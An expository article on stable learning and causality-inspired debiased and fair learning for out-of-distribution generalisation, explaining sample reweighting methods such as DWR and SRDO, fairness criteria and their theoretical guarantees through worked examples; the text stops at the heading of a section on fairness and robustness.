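# Stable learning and causality-inspired fair and debiased learning for out-of-distribution generalisation

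## Why predictors fail on new data and what causal inference offers

Stable learning and debiased learning are families of methods for training predictors that should stay accurate when the data change. Both borrow from causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to distinguish cause and effect from mere association. Stable learning weights training examples differently so that the input variables are no longer correlated. Debiased learning blocks the influence of a particular attribute, such as the background of a photograph, and fair learning does the same for an attribute such as a loan applicant's sex.

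*Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, by Zhang, Cui and colleagues, gives a simple example of the problem. A classifier learns to recognise dogs from photographs, and most of the dogs in the training photographs are in water. The visual features of water are then correlated with those of dogs, and so with the label "dog". The classifier is likely to misclassify a dog on dry land or a cat in water.

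In a hypothetical training set of 500 dog photographs and 500 cat photographs, 450 of the dogs and 50 of the cats are in water, and the rest are on land. A rule that labels animals in water as dogs and animals on land as cats is right on 900 of the photographs. In a new set of the same size where 50 of the dogs and 450 of the cats are in water, the same rule is right on 100.

### Distributions, shifts and environments

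X denotes the inputs (pixels, or measurements on a patient) and Y the outcome to be predicted. The training distribution is the joint probability distribution of X and Y from which the training examples come, and the test distribution is the one that produces the cases on which the model is later used. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples, where loss is a numerical penalty for wrong predictions. ERM works well when the two distributions are the same. *Learning from a Biased Sample* states that the training data must come from the same conditions as those in which the decision rule will operate. ERM selects only for low average loss, so it does not favour correlations that involve the animal over those that involve the water.

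A distribution shift is any difference between the training and test distributions. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means predicting well on data from a distribution that was unknown during training. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that no model can generalise to data that bear no resemblance to its training data. Every method therefore assumes something about which shifts can occur.

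The usual division, which Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, adopt, has two parts. Under covariate shift the distribution of X changes while P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and outcome, stays the same. Under concept shift P(Y|X) itself changes. (*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) counts a third, a change in how frequent each outcome is.)

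The dog photographs can illustrate either covariate shift or concept shift, depending on how sharp they are. If every photograph shows the animal clearly, its shape determines the label whatever the background, and the new collection differs only in having more dogs on land, which is covariate shift. If the photographs are so blurred that the shape doesn't help identify the animal, the background matters. A blurred animal in water is a dog nine times out of ten in the first collection and one time in ten in the second. The most likely label for the same picture has changed, which is concept shift, and a classifier that relied on the water was right to do so given its training data.

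Outside image work, it is harder to tell whether P(Y|X) changes between settings. *Causal Inference and Stable Learning*, a 2019 tutorial by Cui and Zhang, describes a predictor of cancer survival trained at a city hospital, where patients with higher incomes survive more often, and then used at a university hospital, where income matters much less. If income is only a proxy for access to treatment, P(Y|X) may be the same at both hospitals when the records include treatment, but it differs when they leave treatment out.

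An environment is one source or setting of data with its own joint distribution of X and Y: a hospital, a year, a style of image. A spurious correlation is an association with the outcome that holds in the training data but need not hold in other environments. Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments*, split the inputs accordingly. Stable variables, S, determine the expected outcome in every environment. Unstable variables, V, may correlate with S or with the outcome, but add nothing once S is known:

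P(Y | S, V) = P(Y | S), and this relation is the same in all environments.

Their example of S is the ears, noses and whiskers of cats. They call such variables "causal" but grant that "structural" might be a better word, since whiskers do not cause an animal to be a cat. This assumption holds for sharp photographs of dogs in water but not for blurred ones.

A predictor can fail even when the relation between inputs and outcome is the same everywhere, because the fitted model rarely matches the true relation (called model misspecification) or because the data are too few to estimate it precisely. Kuang and colleagues give the example of the lasso, a form of regression that drops many inputs to keep the model small. The coefficients on the remaining inputs then depend on how those inputs vary with the dropped ones. A model that includes a dog's ears but not its muzzle will put some weight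 on water, because water is correlated with the muzzle in the training set, though not in pictures of dogs on land.

Average accuracy can hide such a failure. The rule "water means dog" scores 90% on the training photographs, yet it misclassifies every dog on land and every cat in water. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup (usually a combination of class and attribute) where the model does worst, and which is zero in this example. According to Yu and colleagues, tests with a deliberately small minority group focus on worst-group accuracy, while tests across separate domains mostly report the average.

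### Where spurious correlations come from

Cui and Zhang name three sources of correlation. One is causation. For example, summer raises ice-cream sales and will do so again next year. Correlations from the other two sources may not last.

Confounding arises when a third variable influences two others. In the tutorial's example, income affects both whether a customer is offered a financial product and whether the customer accepts, so offers and acceptances would correlate even if the offer persuaded nobody. In the photographs, the confounder might be the photographer, since duck hunters own dogs and spend time beside lakes, and people who keep cats indoors photograph them on sofas.

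Selection bias can create an association between two variables that have no common cause. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 photographs each of dogs in water, dogs on land, cats in water and cats on land, so that species and water are unrelated. An editor who prefers dogs in water and cats on land keeps 90% of those photographs and 10% of the rest. In the published set, nine out of ten animals in water are dogs. This association exists only among the photographs the editor kept, and an editor with different preferences would produce a different one.

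### Balancing confounders

Statisticians faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did, in observational studies, where the researcher records who received a treatment but does not assign it. Treated and untreated people differ in other ways, so if the treated are younger and recover more often, their age may fully explain the difference. A randomised experiment removes the problem, but it can be expensive, unethical or impossible. Researchers can instead weight the people in the study so that the two groups become comparable.

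Cui and Zhang illustrate the calculation with a hundred people in three groups. Each group's propensity score is the probability that a member receives the treatment.

| Group | Propensity score | Treated | Untreated | Treated, weighted | Untreated, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0.6 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 0.2 | 8 | 32 | 40 | 40 |

Each person's weight is one divided by the probability of their actual treatment status. A treated member of group A counts 1/0.7, or about 1.4 times, and an untreated member counts 1/0.3, or about 3.3 times. After weighting, both columns have the same make-up.

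Suppose the treatment in the table has no effect, and the recovery rate is 90% in group A, 50% in B and 10% in C. In the raw data, 49% of the treated recover, compared with 29% of the untreated. This 20-point difference comes entirely from who got treated. Weighting removes it, and both rates become 38%.

The correction works only if all the confounders are among the recorded variables. Each kind of person must also have some chance of being treated and some chance of going untreated, a condition called overlap. When either chance is close to zero, some weights become very large and the estimate becomes unstable. The model of the propensity score must also be correct, or the weights will be wrong. Later methods avoid this last requirement by searching directly for weights that give the treated and untreated groups the same average on every recorded covariate, an approach called confounder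 balancing.

All of this assumes that the analyst knows which variable is the treatment, but in a prediction task with hundreds of inputs nobody does. Stable learning began by treating each input in turn as the treatment and all the others as its confounders. Shen, Cui and colleagues (2017) did this for binary features in *Causally Regularized Learning with Agnostic Data Selection Bias*. A separate set of weights for each feature would have been too much to compute, so they looked for one set that balances all features as well as possible, and fitted a logistic regression to the weighted examples at the same time. *Improving Multi-Interest Network with Stable Learning* (2022) describes most later work as first learning the weights and then training on the weighted data.

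With "water" as the treatment, the procedure weights the sharp photographs so that dog-like shapes are equally common in pictures with and without water. Giving each picture of a dog on land or a cat in water nine times the weight of the other pictures achieves this. The rule "water means dog" is then only 50% accurate on the weighted data, which is chance level, so using it does not reduce the weighted error that ERM minimises.

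After reweighting, the 100 unusual photographs carry half of the total weight, so any oddity among them has a large effect. If the collection had contained no dogs on land, reweighting could not have made up for their absence. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that overlap, which requires every combination of inputs to occur, is a strong assumption when there are many inputs. Reweighting also does not help with the blurred photographs, where the visible shape is uninformative and water already varies independently of it. Water still predicts the label in those photographs, and making the inputs independent of one another does not remove that association.

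### The same worry about a named attribute

Stable learning does not require anyone to identify the misleading input. Debiased learning starts from an input known or suspected to be misleading, such as the water, and trains the model not to rely on it. Fair learning does the same for a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race on which predictions should not improperly depend, but the reason for excluding it is moral or legal.

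Deleting the attribute from the data is not enough because other inputs often encode it redundantly, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) explain in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. For example, an applicant's occupation and shopping history may together reveal their sex. Fairness criteria therefore constrain the decisions instead of the inputs. Two of these criteria recur throughout the literature, and an invented table of loan decisions, with 100 applicants in each group, is enough to define both.

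| Applicants | Number | Approved by lender 1 | Approved by lender 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, would repay | 60 | 48 | 48 |
| Group 0, would default | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| Group 1, would repay | 30 | 24 | 15 |
| Group 1, would default | 70 | 14 | 35 |

Demographic parity requires that decisions be independent of the protected attribute, so that both groups have the same approval rate. Lender 2 satisfies it, with 50 approvals in each group, but Lender 1 does not, with 56 approvals in one group and 38 in the other.

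Equalised odds requires that decisions be independent of the attribute among applicants with the same true outcome. Lender 1 satisfies this criterion because it approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default in both groups. Lender 2 violates it. Among applicants who would repay, it approves 80% in group 0 but only 50% in group 1. Among those who would default, it approves 5% in group 0 and 50% in group 1.

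Hardt and colleagues use a similar contrast to criticise demographic parity. A lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as lender 2 does, and this may happen without ill will where data on one group are scarce. Demographic parity also rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups differ in true repayment rates. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 60 applicants in group 0 and 30 in group 1. Equalised odds allows this, but it relies on recorded outcomes, which is a weakness if past discrimination helped to produce them.

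Both criteria are defined on a single distribution. If lender 1 opens a branch in a region where its score makes different errors, the 80% and 20% rates may begin to differ between the groups even though the rule is unchanged. Both criteria also depend only on the joint statistics of decision, outcome and attribute, and Hardt and colleagues prove that quite different causal structures can produce identical statistics. This limitation opened the way for causal definitions such as counterfactual fairness, which requires that the decision would have been the same had the applicant's attribute been different.

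The causal view also turns a fairness problem into a distribution-shift problem. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) ask a domain expert to mark which causal pathways in the data are unfair, and define the fairest model as the one that predicts best on a possibly hypothetical dataset without those pathways. In one of their medical examples, patients in different places reach the ultrasound scanner at different stages of disease because referral policies differ. In another, software extracts diagnoses from radiology reports less accurately in some languages. Both produce a model that performs unequally, but the first calls for attention to the images and the second to the labels. The data alone do not reveal which problem is present, so the method depends heavily on the expert. Jones and Glocker conclude that every method for reducing bias, and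 every measure of it, depends on causal assumptions, including ethical ones about which pathways to keep.

### How the field developed

The first papers came from a group around Peng Cui at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The 2017 paper by Shen and colleagues already contained the central idea, which it called global balancing. Its main example was a dog photographed on grass in training and on snow in testing. In 2018 Kuang and colleagues, including the Stanford economist Susan Athey, added a neural network that compresses the inputs before balancing, and supplied proofs. They also proposed judging a predictor by its average error across environments and the spread of its errors around that average.

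Cui and Tong Zhang presented the approach in a 2019 tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *Causal Inference and Stable Learning*, whose abstract announced a benchmark as well as methods. The tutorial slides give two arguments for the approach. In the older one, reweighting makes the variables independent, which exposes the causal variables, and these give stable predictions. The newer one goes directly from independence to stable prediction. *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, by Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, addressed misspecified models in 2020, and StableNet extended the method to deep image networks in 2021.

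In 2022, Cui and Athey argued that machine learning usually uses causal inference to move beyond prediction to interventions and decisions, but that it can also improve prediction itself where stability, explainability and fairness matter. They presented stable learning as common ground between the two fields. The argument is attractive because a single defect, reliance on associations that happen to hold in the training data, would explain why models are unstable, hard to explain and unfair. However, this is a research programme, and a method that fixes one of these problems will not necessarily fix the others.

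Research on sample weights continues, for instance in *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (2025). Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) carry on the wider programme in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*. They describe robustness as stability across environments and fairness as stability under changes to a protected attribute, and attribute the trade-offs between such aims to conflicting requirements. They concede that statistical methods without a causal model may suffice for a single aim and a limited set of changes, but argue that causal knowledge is necessary when several aims must hold together. This is a position paper, supported by case studies from the literature and a simulation.

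Other approaches pursue the same goal as stable learning but use more information. Domain adaptation uses data from the test distribution before deployment, typically a small number of unlabelled examples (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, *Domain Generalization*, 2022). Domain generalisation and invariant learning need no test data, but they usually need training examples sorted by environment, for example by hospital, and look for relations that hold in every environment. Kuang and colleagues object that these methods depend on the diversity of the training environments and cannot deal with a shift that none of them contains. Stable learning works from a single mixture without environment labels, which makes it far easier to apply. However, *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) warns that inputs and outcomes alone may not contain enough information to tell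 stable features from spurious ones. Stable learning therefore decorrelates all features, which Zhang and colleagues call a conservative solution, and assumes that the stable variables are among the inputs.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Whether that assumption holds in practice is an empirical matter, and the evidence comes in five kinds that bear on it very unequally.

A proof covers every case that meets its premises. For example, Kuang and colleagues prove that perfectly balancing weights exist in the limit of unlimited data if every combination of inputs can occur. But no proof can establish that a particular hospital's records meet such premises, or that a few thousand patients are enough to approximate unlimited data.

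In a simulation, the researcher writes the equations that generate the data and so knows which variables are stable. Yu and colleagues describe a standard simulation in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. The noise in X₂ has variance 1, while the variance of X₁ and the variance of the noise in Y both equal v, which differs between environments. Regressing Y on X₁ gives a coefficient of 1 in every environment, but regressing Y on X₂ gives 2v/(2v + 1), which is about 0.67 when v is 1 and 0.89 when v is 4. Simulations can show exactly when a method finds the stable variable and how much data it needs. Their weakness is that the person who designed the method often writes the equations too.

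Controlled experiments use real photographs or texts but arrange the shift, for example by training on dogs on grass and cats on sofas and testing on the reverse. Because the researcher changes only one thing, the cause of any difference in accuracy is clear. But these experiments test a method only on a kind of shift the researcher thought of, and according to Yu and colleagues, most image datasets contain only one kind. Information about the test images can also leak into training. Liu and colleagues note that many image models are first trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that resembles some of the supposedly unseen domains. Jones and Glocker report that a debiasing method often leads on one benchmark and then loses to plain ERM in a more comprehensive comparison.

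Records from other hospitals, regions or years contain natural shifts, so they provide the most direct test short of deployment. But several things change at once in these records, so the cause of a drop in accuracy is seldom identifiable, and there is no ground truth for which variables were stable. Outcomes may also be missing systematically. For example, a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approved them, so equalised odds can be impossible to check on real loan files.

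Doctors, customers and competitors react to a deployed model in ways that no archived dataset records. A hospital or company that installs a new model usually changes other things in the same months, and it rarely keeps an ERM model running alongside for comparison. If it does, and randomly assigns cases to the two models, the result is trustworthy for the period of the trial, but a later shift would require a new trial.

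## Proofs that reweighting removes unstable variables

Importance weighting is an old way to reweight training data when the test distribution is known. It weights each training example by p_test(x)/p_train(x), the ratio of how common its inputs are in the two populations, so that the weighted training data have the same input distribution as the test data. Stable learning has no test data to match, so it chooses weights that make the inputs independent of one another in the weighted data. A proof that this works must show that such weights exist and that a model fitted with them does not use the unstable variables V.

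### Balancing every input at once

In 2018 Kuang and colleagues worked with inputs that are all 0 or 1. Take any two of them, X_j and X_k, and compute the weighted average of X_k twice, among the examples with X_j = 1 and among those with X_j = 0. If the weights have made the two inputs independent, the averages agree. The global balancing loss adds up the squared differences over all pairs:

L(W) = Σ_j Σ_{k≠j} ( avg_W[X_k | X_j = 1] − avg_W[X_k | X_j = 0] )²

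Weighting each example by 1/P(X = x), where x is its combination of inputs, brings this loss to zero. In a very large dataset, combination x makes up a share P(X = x) of the examples, so after weighting every combination has the same total weight. X_k = 1 in half of the combinations with X_j = 1 and in half of those with X_j = 0, so both weighted averages of X_k are 1/2. The inputs are also fully independent, not just in pairs, because each of the 2^p possible combinations of p inputs now has probability 1/2^p, the product of p separate probabilities of 1/2.

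The step from independent inputs to the outcome is short. Examples with the same inputs get the same weight, so weighting does not change P(Y|X). By the definition of stable variables, P(Y | S, V) = P(Y | S). In the weighted data, then,

P_W(Y | V = v) = Σ_s P(Y | S = s) · P_W(S = s | V = v) = Σ_s P(Y | S = s) · P_W(S = s) = P_W(Y)

The first equality uses the definition of S, and the second uses the independence of S and V. After weighting, V has no association with Y that a model could learn.

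In real data, some combinations of inputs never occur. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have more than a million combinations, and few datasets contain even half of them. Kuang and colleagues calculate how large the difference between the two averages can become when the combinations that do occur are weighted equally. With ten inputs, which have 1,024 combinations, the difference can reach 0.5 if 256 are missing. If 512 are missing, it can reach 1, which means there is no balance.

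They also prove an upper bound on the expected loss of a predictor trained with imperfect weights. One term in the bound measures how far the weighted inputs are from independence, and two others shrink as the sample grows. However, the bound applies to the artificial population with independent inputs. Hospital patients do not come from that population, and the combinations of inputs on which the predictor does worst may be common among them.

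### Why weights are needed at all

Weights can help only if the model is misspecified or the data are scarce. If the model can represent E[Y|X], the expected outcome given the inputs, and the data are unlimited, ordinary regression recovers E[Y|X]. Since E[Y|X] depends only on the stable variables S, the unstable variables V get coefficients of zero. Weighted regression gives the same answer. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary least squares is enough when the inputs are few and discrete and there is plenty of data.

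The 2020 paper by Kuang and colleagues works out the case of misspecification. The true relation is

Y = β·S + g(S) + 0·V + noise

where g(S) stands for curves and interactions. The analyst fits a linear model in S and V and leaves out g(S). In the simplest case, where V has mean zero and is uncorrelated with S, the coefficient on V is E[V·g(S)] / E[V²] instead of zero. V serves as a proxy for the missing term. The proxy improves predictions as long as V and g(S) stay correlated in the same way, and nothing in the stability assumption requires them to.

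An invented example shows the size of the effect. A patient's temperature S is too low (−1), normal (0) or too high (1), each with probability one third. The patient needs treatment (Y = 1) whenever the temperature is abnormal, so Y = S². After taking the temperature, ward staff put a sticker on the chart. The sticker's value V is 0 or 1 and equals S² with probability 0.9.

A linear regression of Y on S and V gives S a coefficient of zero, because patients with high and low temperatures need treatment equally often and the two effects cancel. The covariance of V and Y is 0.178 and the variance of V is 0.232, so V's coefficient is 0.178/0.232, or about 0.77. The model therefore relies entirely on the sticker. Its mean squared error is 0.09 at the hospital where it was trained, but 0.67 at a hospital where the sticker equals S² only one time in ten. Predicting 2/3 for every patient would give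 an error of 0.22 at both hospitals.

The sticker is still useful if its meaning changes only a little. The regression beats the constant prediction at any hospital where the sticker equals S² more than about 71% of the time. Removing V therefore protects against large shifts but lowers accuracy when the shift is small or absent. Kuang and colleagues likewise expect their own method to do worse than standard regression on test data that resemble the training data.

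A much simpler repair is to add a column for S². The model is then correct, so S² gets a coefficient of 1 and V gets zero without any weights. A neural network can usually learn such a curve, so misspecification is a weaker reason for weighting large networks than for weighting linear regression. Scarce data is still a reason to weight them, but uneven weights make an estimate depend on fewer examples, which does the most harm when examples are already scarce.

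### Two ways of finding the weights

Dividing by P(X = x) is impractical with many inputs and impossible with continuous ones, where hardly any combination occurs twice. The method in the 2020 paper, decorrelated weighting regression (DWR), looks for weights that minimise the squared weighted covariances between inputs:

Σ_{j≠k} Cov_W(X_j, X_k)²

Zero covariance is a weaker condition than independence. Two bounded inputs are independent only if E[X_j^a · X_k^b] equals E[X_j^a] · E[X_k^b] for all powers a and b. DWR imposes this only for a = b = 1. An analyst can add squares and products as extra columns to cover higher powers.

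Kuang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, some set of weights brings the loss to zero as the sample grows. One such set is the product of the inputs' separate densities divided by their joint density. Because many other sets also work, they add a penalty on the sum of squared weights to favour the most even solution, and prove that this solution is unique for suitable penalty sizes. The full algorithm alternates between updating the weights and updating the regression coefficients, holding the other fixed each time. The computation needed for each round grows with the number of examples and with the square of the number of inputs.

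The proof shows that the weights remove the correlation between V and S, but it doesn't cover the correlation between V and the omitted term g(S), which caused the bias. That correlation also fell in experiments by Kuang and colleagues, but it doesn't have to. In the temperature example, the sticker is equally common on the charts of patients with high and low temperatures, so S and V are uncorrelated from the start. Equal weights already bring the decorrelation loss to zero, and the penalty on uneven weights selects them, so V keeps its coefficient of 0.77. Adding S² to the decorrelation step would solve the problem, but an analyst who thought of S² could have put it in the regression instead.

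A method that targets full independence appeared at about the same time. Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, called it the sample reweighted decorrelation operator (SRDO). It turns the search for weights into a classification task:

1. Build an artificial dataset of the same size by filling each column with values drawn at random from the same column of the real data. This keeps the distribution of every input but breaks the links between them.
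2. Train a classifier to distinguish artificial rows from real ones.
3. Weight each real row by the classifier's odds, which are the estimated probability that the row is artificial divided by the probability that it is real.
4. Divide all weights by their mean.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds from a perfect classifier equal the density ratio

w(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂) · … · P(x_p) / P(x₁, x₂, …, x_p)

and weighting by this ratio makes the inputs independent. Patients with a normal temperature and a sticker, for instance, are 3.3% of the real rows in the example and 21.1% of the artificial ones, so each gets a weight of 6.3. For logistic regression the odds need a further division by p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the predicted probability of the outcome, because logistic regression implicitly weights examples by that quantity already.

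Shen and colleagues justify the procedure with a bound on the error of the coefficients. They write the outcome as a linear function of the inputs plus a misspecification term b(x), which is never larger than δ in absolute value, plus noise. γ² denotes the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' covariance matrix, which is the variance of the inputs along the direction in which they vary least. If two inputs are almost copies of each other, their difference hardly varies and γ is close to zero. With unlimited data, and inputs scaled to have length at most 1, the error satisfies

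‖β̂ − β‖ ≤ 2δ/γ + δ

This holds because least squares finds the best linear fit to b(x). An error of Δ in the slopes adds a component with variance at least γ²‖Δ‖² to the predictions. This variance cannot exceed that of b(x), which is at most δ², so ‖Δ‖ is at most δ/γ. The intercept contributes at most another δ/γ + δ.

If two inputs each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99, γ is 0.1. A linear model that is off by at most 0.05 everywhere can still have slopes that are off by up to 0.5, no matter how much data there is. If the inputs are uncorrelated, γ is 1 and the slopes are off by at most 0.05.

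Weighting replaces γ with γ̃, its value in the weighted data, but makes the estimate noisier. With n examples and noise of standard deviation σ, the total error is of the order of

δ/γ̃ + √(E[w²]/n) · σ/γ̃

The first term is bias from misspecification, which more data do not reduce. The second is random error. E[w²] is 1 when all weights are equal and increases as they become more uneven. Giving equal total weight to all six combinations of temperature and sticker raises it to 2.8, so 1,000 patients give an effective sample size of 360. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that for small samples the reduction in bias may not be worth the extra noise.

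This bound proves less than the argument for binary inputs. The bias falls to the order of δ rather than to zero, because b(x) may depend on any input, including V. The guarantee is also harder to meet when there are many inputs. If all weighted correlations are at most ξ, then γ̃² is at least 1 − (p − 1)ξ. With 100 inputs, this lower bound is useful only if all 4,950 correlations are below about 0.01.

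### Which variables survive the weighting

In *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) treated reweighting as a way to select variables. Their procedure finds weights that make the inputs independent, fits a weighted linear regression, and keeps the inputs with nonzero coefficients.

A set of inputs A is stable if E[Y | A] = E[Y | X], meaning that the remaining inputs do not change the expected outcome once A is known. A minimal stable variable set is a stable set from which no input can be removed without losing stability. In the temperature example, it contains only the thermometer reading. The minimal set is unique if every combination of input values has positive density. The proof shows that if two sets are stable, so is the set of inputs they share, which rules out two different minimal sets.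 Without positive density, uniqueness can fail. If a second thermometer always gave the same reading as the first, either reading alone would be a minimal stable set, and the two sets would share no inputs.

The minimal stable variable set is the smallest set of inputs that makes all others irrelevant to the mean of Y, whereas the Markov boundary is the smallest set that makes all others irrelevant to the whole distribution of Y. If X₁ determines the mean of Y and X₂ only its variance, the minimal stable set is {X₁} and the Markov boundary is {X₁, X₂}. The smaller set suffices for squared loss. Xu and colleagues argue that it is also easier to find, because searches for the Markov boundary usually rely on tests of conditional independence, which are known to be unreliable.

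They prove that a set of inputs allows optimal prediction under every covariate shift if and only if it is stable. This gives limited support for selecting variables, because the set of all inputs is also stable and the theorem assumes a learning algorithm that can approximate any conditional expectation. Given enough data, such an algorithm predicts equally well if it keeps V. The case for the minimal set therefore again depends on the model being too restricted or the sample too small.

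Two further theorems cover the weighted regression with unlimited data and perfect weights. According to the stronger one, any weights that make the inputs independent give a coefficient of exactly zero to every input outside the minimal stable set. Suppose X_i is such an input. E[Y|X] is then some function f of the other inputs, and weighting does not change it. After weighting, X_i is independent of the other inputs and therefore uncorrelated with f. Because the inputs are uncorrelated with one another, the coefficient on X_i is its weighted covariance with Y, which is zero, divided by its weighted variance. The proof does not restrict the shape of f, so a linear regression can give V zero coefficients even when E[Y|X] is far from linear.

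The theorem about inputs inside the set is weaker. For each such input, some independence weights give it a non-zero coefficient, but others may give it a coefficient of zero. The following table shows three sets of independence weights for the temperature example, scaled to average 1.

| Temperature S | Sticker V | Share of patients | Weights 1/P(S,V) | SRDO weights | Asymmetric weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
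| −1 | 1 | 30% | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| −1 | 0 | 3.3% | 5.00 | 3.67 | 2.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.3% | 5.00 | 6.33 | 5.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 30% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.3% | 5.00 | 3.67 | 7.50 |

All three reduce the coefficient on the sticker from 0.77 to 0. But with the weights 1/P(S,V), high and low temperatures are still equally common, so S is uncorrelated with S² and also gets a coefficient of 0. The model then predicts 2/3 for everyone, which makes it useless for deciding whom to treat, although its error is the same at every hospital with the same mix of temperatures. SRDO's weights give the same result, because they preserve the distribution of each input and temperature was already symmetric.

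The asymmetric weights make low, normal and high temperatures occur in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, independently of the sticker. High temperatures are now more common than low ones, so S correlates with S² and gets a coefficient of 0.2. The regression predicts poorly. It gives 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for low, normal and high temperatures, when the correct values are 1, 0 and 1, and on the original patients it does slightly worse than the constant 2/3. But it is useful for selecting variables. Once the analyst drops V, a flexible model fitted to S alone predicts perfectly at any hospital.

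Xu and colleagues' formal definition also requires every input to have a weighted mean of zero. In this example, that would make high and low temperatures equally common, so S would get a coefficient of zero under all permitted weights and the theorem would be false. The proof never uses this requirement, and the theorem holds if one drops the requirement and fits the regression with an intercept.

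Xu and colleagues say that a stable variable very rarely goes undetected. Its coefficient is exactly zero only through an exact coincidence, such as perfect symmetry. But a nearly symmetric input with a U-shaped effect gets a coefficient near zero, and in a finite sample V's coefficient is not exactly zero either, so there may be no cutoff that separates them. U-shaped effects are common in medicine, where both high and low temperature, weight or blood pressure can be dangerous.

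The standard algorithms also do not search for weights that would reveal such an input. SRDO does not use the outcome when it computes weights. For DWR, the choice among solutions can depend on the random starting point. *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* proves that a stricter version of DWR, which also sets the weighted means to zero, has infinitely many solutions if it has any and the number of examples n exceeds p(p + 1)/2 + 1, where p is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, 57 examples are enough. The paper's method averages several solutions to reduce noise, but this does not make the weights any more likely to reveal a stable variable with a symmetric effect.

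In a last theorem, Xu and colleagues drop the ideal conditions and bound the squared distance between the estimated coefficients and those that perfect weights would give with unlimited data. One part of the bound comes from the limited sample and shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Another is proportional to ε², the mean squared error of the weights, and shrinks only if the weights improve. More data alone will therefore not correct a method that converges to the wrong weights. They expect this problem to affect DWR more than SRDO, because DWR removes only linear correlation. The theorem requires ε to be small relative to the smallest eigenvalue of the weighted covariance matrix, so it does not cover badly estimated weights.

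All of these results concern E[Y|X], which suits regression with squared loss and binary classification. Xu and colleagues leave multiclass classification to future work, so their theorems do not cover most of the image classifiers that researchers have tried reweighting on.

### What the assumptions exclude

Xu and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume positive density, meaning that every combination of input values can occur, because data always contain some uncertainty. Ordinary datasets break this assumption by construction. For example, a patient's blood group can be coded as four yes-or-no columns, no two of which can both be "yes", so no weights can make the columns independent. In their application to WeChat advertising records, Kuang and colleagues kept only the user features that were present in between 20% and 80% of cases. This filter protects against rare values of single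 features but not against missing combinations. They also expect their compression of the inputs to make overlap easier to achieve, and support this with a lemma about preserving the distances between points. But preserving distances does not guarantee that every combination of values has positive probability.

Even where every combination of inputs can occur, some weights may be unmanageably large. For two normally distributed inputs with a correlation of 0.5 or more, E[w²] is infinite under SRDO's ideal weights, and so is the random error in the bound above. Shen and colleagues avoid this in their existence proof by assuming that the density ratio stays between two fixed limits. Their simulations use normal inputs with correlations from 0.5 to 0.9, which do not satisfy that assumption. In practice, analysts cap the weights, but capped weights no longer make the inputs fully independent.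 Xu and colleagues try caps of 5, 10 and 20 in their simulations. The same difficulty arises in the older problem of adapting to a given target distribution. For that problem, *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) observes that the usual conditions on importance weights often fail in practice, and develops estimates for ratios without an upper limit.

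The 2020 paper by Kuang and colleagues assumes no unobserved confounding, meaning that all stable variables are among the recorded inputs. If the records in the cancer example leave out treatment, income belongs to the minimal stable variable set of the recorded inputs, so the weights are not supposed to remove it. The method can then work as the theorems describe and still produce a predictor that fails at the university hospital, where income matters less.

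The proofs assume that covariate shift is the only kind of shift, which rules out selection that depends on the outcome. Suppose S and Y are each 0 or 1 and are equal 80% of the time, and V is a coin flip unrelated to either. An archive keeps 90% of the cases in which V equals Y and 10% of the others. Among the archived cases with S = 1, the outcome is 1 in 97% of those with V = 1 but only 31% of those with V = 0. V now helps predict Y even when S is known, and weights that depend only on the inputs cannot remove this relationship because they don't change P(Y|X). Kuang and colleagues note that this kind of selection violates their central assumption, although they include it in their simulations.

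*Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) makes the weaker assumption that only some input features have a constant relation to the outcome, while P(Y|X) as a whole may differ between hospitals. Ordinary importance weighting then no longer gives the desired result. The weights must also account for how common the values of those features are in each environment. This requires training data from more than one environment, which stable learning does not assume.

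Kuang and colleagues allow three causal arrangements: S and V are unrelated, S causes V, or V causes S. Y does not cause any input in these arrangements. But many medical predictors use symptoms as inputs, and diseases cause symptoms.

The standard simulation in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂ shows the consequence. When the noise in Y has variance v and the noise in X₂ has variance 1, the best prediction of Y is

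E[Y | X₁, X₂] = X₁/(v + 1) + v·X₂/(v + 1)

With v = 1, each input gets a coefficient of 0.5. Both inputs belong to the minimal stable variable set of the training data, although the right coefficients differ between environments. Because the linear model is correct here, reweighting with any weights that depend only on the inputs gives the same coefficients in a large sample. The mean squared error in training is 0.5. If the noise variance of X₂ later increases to 16, the error rises to 4.25. A predictor that uses only X₁ has an error of 1 in both environments.

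## Proofs that link fairness to robustness

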